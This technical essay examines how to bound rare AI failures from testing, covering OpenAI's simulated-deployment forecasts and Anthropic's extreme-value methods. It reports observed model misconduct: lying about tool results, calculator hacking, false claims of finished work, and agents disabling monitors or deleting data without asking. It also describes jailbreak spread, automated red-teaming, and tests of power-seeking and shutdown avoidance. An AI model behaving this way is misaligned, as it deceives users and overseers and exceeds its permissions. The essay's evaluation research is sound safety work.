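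A limit on relative frequency is more useful for rare failures. Suppose no input is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the test, so that P(x) ≤ M × Q(x) for every x. Then

r(P) = Σ P(x) f(x) ≤ M × Σ Q(x) f(x) = M × r(Q).

The bound is now multiplied by M, but further testing can still reduce it. After 100,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the test rate is 3 in 100,000, so with M = 20 the bound on the deployment rate is 60 in 100,000. To restore the original bound, the developer needs 20 times as many trials, which for the assistant means 6,000 years of traffic instead of 300.

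The two conditions can also be combined. If the limit M holds for all but a share ε of deployment traffic, the deployment rate is at most M × r(Q) + ε.

| What links deployment to the test | Highest failure rate in use after 100,000 clean trials, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The distributions are identical | 3 in 100,000 |
| No input is more than 20 times as likely in use | 60 in 100,000 |
| The same, except for one message in 1,000 | 160 in 100,000 |
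| Total variation distance of at most 1% | about 1,000 in 100,000 |
| Nothing | 100% |

### New uses and deliberate attacks

If a new use had no chance of appearing in the test, Q(x) is zero while P(x) is not, and no finite limit M is large enough. This happens constantly with text, because people ask about events that took place after the test and most long messages are unique. A developer therefore has to group messages into kinds, such as homework questions or requests for medical advice, and compare how common each kind is in the test and in deployment. The developer must also assume that the system fails about as often on new messages of a given kind as on old ones. An entirely new kind of message, which might arrive because the new model can do something the old one could not, still has no counterpart in the test.

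New uses also increase d, but the bound r(Q) + d is then often pessimistic, because it covers the case where the system fails on every unfamiliar message. Ordinary users have no reason to seek out messages that make it fail.

Attackers, however, try prompts on the released model, keep the ones that work and share them, so the deployment distribution depends on the model's weaknesses. Suppose a jailbreak always works but had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing on any test trial. A long test record without failures would then be unsurprising. If the jailbreak spreads until one message in a million contains it, it is a million times more likely in deployment than in testing, so M is at least a million. At a billion messages a day, the assistant would fail 1,000 times a day, although neither the model nor the test record has changed.

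An average failure rate is of little use against such people. A tester can instead check whether the model withstands a fixed amount of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a test with automated attackers that adjust their approach to the model's answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much stricter than requiring a low average failure rate. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The result applies only to attackers like those in the test, and people may find methods that the automated attackers did not.

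### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for ordinary traffic, where the aim is to make Q resemble P as closely as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and discard the rest. The new model then writes the next response.

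An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each response for the kinds already on the list. The share of responses it flags is the forecast rate for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Here a trial is one response, Q is the set of prefixes from the old model's users, and P is the set that the new model's users will produce. P and Q would differ even if the same people asked for the same things, because a prefix includes the model's earlier answers, and the old model wrote the ones in Q. Williams and colleagues simulate only one response per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

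They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour are kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment and help with violence. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work it had not done. None of the 20 is a catastrophic event. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four versions, the observed rates of these categories ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses.

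Real conversations are much better than hand-picked ones for estimating how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's older benchmark, Challenging Prompts, consists of user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 21% of the benchmark's harassment prompts, but to only 0.06% of messages in real use. For extremism, all four model versions had a failure rate of zero on the benchmark, while the rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6.

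Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified simulated chats as tests about as rarely as it did real chats.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and observed rates for 20 categories in each of three releases. Across these 60 comparisons, the rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a forecast of 10 per 100,000, a typical observed rate would be about 7 or 15.

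The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures show a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes each rate stays the same as for GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the published figures, per 100,000 responses.

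| Behaviour | Observed rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation is most useful when a rate changes. It correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which assuming no change would have missed. Among forbidden-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts benchmark. Three of the benchmark's six misses were for extremism, where its scores were all zero and so showed no change.

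#### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, filing their predictions and methods of analysis before they saw the results. The first was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). They attribute this to many rates barely changing between the two models and to the simulation's own bias. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where they changed less.

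The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, because they provide the most observations. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for nearly all of the difference in the total score. The test therefore provides little evidence about accuracy for the rarest categories, which matter most for a claim about catastrophes.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts. In the final analysis it was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation. Their first forecasts, filed before the release, gave p = 0.13. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts, which gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts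 look worse than they were, and correcting it raised p to 0.047.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none. If an auditor would notice even a single case, the rule of three would give a much lower limit, about 0.4 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues assume only that their audit finds any behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. They also allow for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and require at most a 5% chance that any of them occurs at the threshold rate but appears fewer than ten times in the sample. To meet that requirement, the threshold must be high enough that each kind would be expected to appear 20 times, and 20 in 700,000 is about 3 in 100,000.

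This bound is more realistic than one that assumes a perfect auditor, but the ten-example rule is also an assumption. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from one retrospective test, in which the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using older conversations. The audit found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT during the period. They call this evidence limited because the behaviour was fairly common.

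An accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader is accurate either. The same grader scores both the simulated and the real responses, so if it misses half the cases in each, the forecast will still match the observed rate. For the misconduct categories, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, and it could miss deception if future models stop revealing their intentions there.

### The 21-fold miss

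In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would be 1.7 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The observed rate was 35.2, more than triple GPT-5.2's.

Chance cannot explain an error this large. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations, so the forecast corresponds to about three cases. An ordinary 95% upper bound from that count is about 4 per 100,000, which would have been correct for the simulation but is only a ninth of the rate observed in deployment.

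Williams and colleagues separate the error caused by the simulated environment from the error caused by using prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. They first run GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Apart from sampling noise, any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment. They then compare this run with the original simulation, which used GPT-5.2's prefixes. Both runs use the same environment, so the difference between them reflects the change in prefixes. The two errors can partly cancel each other.

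The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the environment errors arose mainly because they generated responses with different software from what serves users, and they say they have since fixed this. They find the result encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict how people's use will change.

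An imperfect environment, however, is a separate problem for a bound from the link between P and Q. Both conditions above assume that the tested and released systems have the same chance of failure on each input. If the released system can fail up to k times as often on the same input, the bound has to be multiplied by k as well as M. A developer who saw no cases of some behaviour in 200,000 simulated responses would have an upper bound of 1.5 per 100,000. Allowing for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would raise it to about 32 per 100,000.

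The factor of 2.5 is not an estimate of M. For any one kind of failure, the ratio r(P)/r(Q) is an average of P(x)/Q(x) over the inputs that cause that failure. Researchers can measure this ratio only after the failure has occurred in both settings, so they cannot measure it for a catastrophe that has never occurred. A small shift for harassment or fabricated facts is weak evidence about the shift for a catastrophe, because someone seeking help with a pathogen may respond to a more capable model very differently from someone who swears at a chatbot.

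Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one deployment to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations instead of a long historical sample. A bound based on any sample would still need to allow for later changes.

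The forecasts are useful as a check only if developers later compare them with what happened. In its safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly validate its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. It said it would prioritise such checks in future.

### The traffic left out

The 1.3 million conversations come only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI staff, software that connects to the models directly, and Codex, the company's coding agent. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as most representative of the traffic left after this filtering. If the excluded traffic makes up a tenth of all messages, the sample alone cannot rule out an overall failure rate of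 10%.

The missing traffic is unlikely to resemble the rest. People planning something harmful have an obvious reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse permission to use their data. Many of the most consequential tasks also go through Codex or direct connections, where a model can change files and run programs.

Agents are harder to simulate because their inputs include the results of their own actions. If an agent deletes a file, its next command must run on a system without that file. Running an unreleased model on live systems would solve this, but could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead use a second model to simulate the response to each action. They give this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

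OpenAI tested the realism of this arrangement on about 120,000 coding sessions by its staff. A judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. This is good evidence of realism in typical sessions, but it provides no assurance about a difference that affects one session in a million, even though such a difference could lead to a catastrophe.

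OpenAI used the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged 34 of the new model's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. This level includes actions such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor found no cases at the highest level, which covers actions that appear to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

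By the rule of three, zero cases in 54,218 tasks gives an upper bound of 5.5 per 100,000, or about one task in 18,000. This bound applies to tasks that OpenAI's employees assign, in a simulated environment, as judged by OpenAI's monitor. OpenAI warns that the results do not directly measure the safety of external use, because outside users have different tasks. It presents the results mainly as a comparison between two models. They are better suited to that, since both models face the same tasks and some of the simulation's errors should affect both models equally.

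### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. Such forecasts are useful to an outside auditor with no other data, but they are far too imprecise to confirm a low rate of misbehaviour.

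Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. Old conversations could also reveal new faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages at about the same rate as in real use, even though their writers had never used the model.

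The forecasts were least accurate for the kinds of use that have changed most. Six of the misconduct categories are closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have completed a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the others. The exact figure is doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all the categories. But larger errors for these six make sense, because the sampled WildChat conversations contain little of the long, tool-based work for which people now use these models. About two-thirds of the conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

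When the grader could not see the model's reasoning, as an outside auditor usually could not, the average error for the misconduct categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where a grader has to know what the model believed.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their answers. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. One explanation may be that common faults reliably indicate rare and severe ones, in which case developers could use ordinary conversations to assess catastrophic risk. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll point out, is that Petri's overall scores may themselves depend mostly on common faults,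 such as complying too readily or making things up. They do not know which explanation is right. Even if the first is, developers could not tell from a ranking whether any of the models is safe enough.

### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says the method, as used in these experiments, cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For the hypothetical assistant, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day.

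Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and a simulation with no failures could not rule out a rate 30 times as high. They suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. They add that even this would not be enough if the danger comes from a new ability that the old conversations rarely trigger.

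## Anthropic's forecasts of rare behaviour from small tests

A test with no failures can still help predict future failures, because some prompts come closer than others to producing one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply on the thousandth attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single attempt, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

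*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at Anthropic, forecasts rare behaviour using differences in how likely prompts are to elicit it. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single sampled response will usually not show the behaviour whether this probability is one in 100 or one in a billion, but the prompt with the higher probability is far more dangerous in use. The method measures elicitation probabilities for a few hundred test prompts, then extrapolates from the highest ones to predict how high the probabilities will get among the tens of thousands of prompts that users might send.

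### Three measures of risk

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the elicitation probabilities of the n prompts that a model receives in use. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the largest of these probabilities.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

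The same model can look much riskier on one of the three measures than on another. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no prompt comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

Of the three measures, aggregate risk is the closest to a claim about catastrophes. For the hypothetical assistant, a limit of 0.01 expected incidents a year means an aggregate risk of about 1% over the year. Worst-query risk matters more when people share prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour.

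### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers have long used it to estimate how high a river will rise in a once-in-a-century flood when they have only a few decades of records. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One type has a hard upper limit, and another has a heavy tail, in which very large values are relatively common. The third, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that thins exponentially, so each equal step up in value divides the number of observations above that value by the same factor.

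Jones and colleagues assume a tail of the Gumbel type. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so they first convert each elicitation probability p to a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score ψ rises as p rises. It is −2.0 when p is 0.06%, zero when p is 37%, and 4.6 when p is 99%.

Next, they take the ten highest scores in the test. For each, they estimate S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above it, and they fit a straight line:

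ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a,

which they convert back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and one in 100 scores above −2.0 while one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore adds 0.5 to the highest score. The last two rows are forecasts.

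| Number of prompts | Highest score, ψ | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. It reaches an elicitation probability of 50% at a score of about 0.37, which corresponds to one prompt in 5.4 million. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment. They draw common elicitation probabilities from the test results and rarer ones from the fitted line.

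They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as developers use more computing power to optimise it. Taking the worst of a growing number of prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar curve. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

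### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The researchers used separate tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

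Measuring each elicitation probability by sampling thousands of responses would have cost too much, so they used three proxies for a harmful answer:

- The first is the probability that the model produces one particular sentence containing a key fact. It is cheap to calculate exactly, but it leaves out every other way of conveying the same information.
- The second is the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. It is equally cheap, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.
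- The third is the share of sampled responses that contain the informative word anywhere. It is closest to real misuse and costs the most.

A response can contain the right word and still be useless to an attacker, so even the third proxy does not directly measure catastrophe.

The comparison method, which Jones and colleagues call the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They measure error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

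| Forecast | Average log error, Gumbel method | Average log error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk, particular sentence | 1.7 (about 50-fold) | 2.4 (about 240-fold) |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency, informative word | 0.8 (about 6-fold) | 3.7 (about 4,500-fold) |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, particular sentence | 1.3 (about 19-fold) | 2.5 (about 330-fold) |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 (about 11-fold) | 4.1 (about 12,500-fold) |

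The Gumbel method is clearly better than the baseline. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short public summary, gives the most favourable misuse result, which is that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. Given the average log error of 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

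The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues give special attention to underestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

Anthropic also ran a smaller experiment with the third proxy, sampling 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. In the hardest cases, every test prompt had an elicitation probability below 50% but at least one deployment prompt was above 50%. The forecast correctly went above 50% in three-quarters of these cases. This accuracy is encouraging, but a few hundred samples can measure only fairly large probabilities, and the deployments contained at most 10,000 prompts.

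The other main experiment was about misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as sales or medical assistant. Under each system prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the misaligned option.

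The Gumbel method's forecasts of the worst system prompt were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller in the most important case, when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice. The errors were then 14 points for the Gumbel method and 18 for the baseline. The two methods were about equally accurate when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score. They also warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how it behaves in open-ended work.

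### Why a forecast is not yet a certificate

A certificate needs an upper bound. A 95% upper bound should fall below the true value at most 5% of the time, but the misuse forecasts fell below it 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues do not present the forecasts as bounds, and they list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

Adding such an estimate would make the invented example look much worse. Even if the tail is exactly straight, ten scores determine its slope only roughly. A standard calculation for exponential tails shows that, at 95% confidence, the highest score could be rising 1.9 times as fast as estimated, gaining about 0.96 for each tenfold increase in prompts instead of 0.5. If the highest score were −2.0 at 100 prompts, the worst of 100,000 prompts would then have an elicitation probability of about 66%, instead of the 19% originally forecast.

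*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the usual way of estimating S(ψ) tends to make the forecast too high when the tail is straight, so the method is somewhat cautious by accident. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment contains. This may help explain why fewer than half of the misuse forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum do not consider it a dependable safety margin, because its size varies with the settings and the shape of the tail.

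#### The shape of the tail

If the tail thins more slowly than an exponential tail, the straight line gives forecasts that are too low, and a small sample may not reveal the problem. Hydrologists have had this problem with rainfall. *A Critical Review of Probability of Extreme Rainfall* reports that the Gumbel distribution looks appropriate with only a few years of measurements, but long records show that it can seriously underestimate the largest downpours.

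*Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) recounts that simple extreme value methods gave little cause for concern in Venezuela before December 1999, when more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day. *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* attributes the failure to an inaccurate model of the tail and poor treatment of clusters of rare events. A later analysis, *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling*, allowed for uncertainty in the predictions and for differences between seasons. It found that the 1999 event had a sizeable probability and that planners could have anticipated it. Forecasts of rare behaviour in language models can likewise be falsely reassuring if they leave out uncertainty.

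The evidence on language models is mixed. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of four open models' responses to 30,000 prompts each. After a suitable transformation, the tails of the scores were close to the Gumbel type or slightly lighter. This supports the assumption indirectly, because Zhou scored how toxic each response was, not how likely each prompt was to produce a toxic one.

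Zhou also found that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to greatly change the shape of the tail of its score distribution. The pilot data had passed a standard test of fit, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was only a thirtieth as large. The pilot estimates relied on the 100 highest scores. Jones and colleagues can use ten only because they assume the tail's shape and estimate just its position and slope. With so few scores, they would be unlikely to notice if the assumed shape were wrong.

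#### Dangerous prompts missing from the test

A larger problem arises if the most dangerous prompts belong to a separate group too rare to appear in the test, like the once-in-10-million failure in the OpenAI researchers' example. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the ten highest test scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, so a line through them would describe only ordinary prompts. A more flexible curve would not help, because the test contains no information about the missing group.

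Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The elicitation probability was the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. A change in users can't explain the error, because they split the prompts at random, and neither can a long extrapolation, because the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

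The WildChat results probably differ from those of the misuse experiments partly because of the prompts. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the misuse prompts on a topic from one set of instructions, whereas WildChat's prompts came from many people with different aims. A random sample of real traffic would be more like WildChat, and perhaps even more varied.

Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This is the strongest of the links between testing and deployment discussed for OpenAI's simulated deployments. They acknowledge that attackers and new uses can break this assumption, and the tail is especially sensitive to such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. In one of their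 experiments, where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds.

#### The distance to a near-zero claim

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect forecasts for billions of prompts to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Forecasting from a test of a million prompts to the hypothetical assistant's 365 billion messages a year would require extrapolating by a factor of 365,000. With a longer extrapolation, more kinds of prompt can be too rare for the test but common enough to appear in use.

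The fitted line also rises without limit, so for a large enough deployment the method always forecasts a prompt that elicits the behaviour nearly every time. A developer can use the method to estimate how soon such a prompt will appear, but not to show that none exists.

A forecast of trouble is much easier to act on than a forecast of safety. If the forecast reaches a high elicitation probability within a week's traffic, a developer has good reason to fix the model before release, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. After a low forecast, the developer still has to rule out that the tail departs from the fitted line and that the test missed a group of prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability after release. This would update the forecast with real traffic and, if the danger grows gradually, give some warning before a failure.

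The method can also help testers decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used it to predict whether a cheap model writing many attack prompts or an expensive one writing fewer would find the more dangerous prompt. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. Choosing between two models this way requires less precision than certifying a near-zero probability.

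### Better measurements and more predictable models

Later work has replaced the proxies with more direct measurements. Angell and colleagues used a grading model to decide whether each full response was harmful, and importance sampling to estimate small elicitation probabilities with less compute. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, then estimated the elicitation probability for each of the 7,725 versions.

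Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimates. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A tester who measures only the original wording, however precisely, could therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the versions to forecast the worst-query risk for the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ is

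1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts were close to the observed results. But the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests, but it is little evidence about new kinds of request.

Other researchers have extrapolated different quantities. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts at each harmful request to predict how often attackers will succeed with many attempts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) directly estimates the probability of extreme behaviour for a stated distribution of prompts.

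Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the existing forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly divide a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

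Training a model to make forecasts of its behaviour more accurate can also make it less safe, because a forecast can be accurate even when the risk is high. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block the part of each training signal that would raise a prompt's risk. They also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, this version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

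Training on a risk score can make the score less trustworthy. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters. The model revealed the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

The researchers trained models of up to eight billion parameters and tested them only on the kinds of prompt used in training. The training set has to be as large as the deployment it represents, at least for the rare prompts that matter. A developer who has never encountered a dangerous kind of prompt cannot include it in that set, so the trained model's forecast could miss it.

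## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Anthropic's forecasts extrapolate a line from common behaviour to rare behaviour, so they fail if the rare behaviour departs from that line. A tester can instead try to measure the rare behaviour itself, by sampling in a way that makes failures common and then correcting the estimate for the changed sampling. The right sampling method depends on why the failures are rare.

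Some failures are rare because few inputs cause them. A model might misbehave every time it reads one string of characters, and never otherwise. Other failures are rare because the model chooses its words partly at random, so an ordinary request might get a harmful answer once in a million attempts.

As before, P(x) is the probability that input x comes up in use, and f(x) is the probability that it produces a failure. The string of characters has an f(x) of 1 but a tiny P(x), while the ordinary request has a tiny f(x) and may have a large P(x). A tester who sent the ordinary request a million times would learn something about its f(x) but nothing about the string's.

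### Rare inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, Alignment Research Center, 2024) isolates the effect of rare inputs by using models that always choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), so each input has one fixed output. The model's choice of a particular target token serves as a harmless stand-in for failure.

The inputs come from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and unconnected Spanish words. The models have one, two or four layers, and are small enough that Wu and Hilton could run them on 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution and get good estimates of the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about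 65,000 runs of the model, too few to expect ordinary sampling to produce a given target token even once.

#### Importance sampling over inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q in which failures are more common than in P. It gives each failure a weight of P(x)/Q(x), so that

failure rate = average, over inputs drawn from Q, of [P(x)/Q(x)] × (1 if x fails, 0 if not).

Suppose the true rate is one in a million and Q makes every failing input 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 draws from Q will fail, and each failure counts as 1/100,000. The estimate is 100/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in a million.

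Here the tester specifies both P and Q, so their ratio is known, unlike in OpenAI's simulated deployments. The hard part is choosing a good Q. One of Wu and Hilton's methods estimates how much each token in each position raises the target's score, and samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. Their other method can find such combinations by taking a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score.

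Both methods have to find inputs that fail. If no draw fails, the estimate is zero, whatever the true rate.

#### Extrapolating from activations

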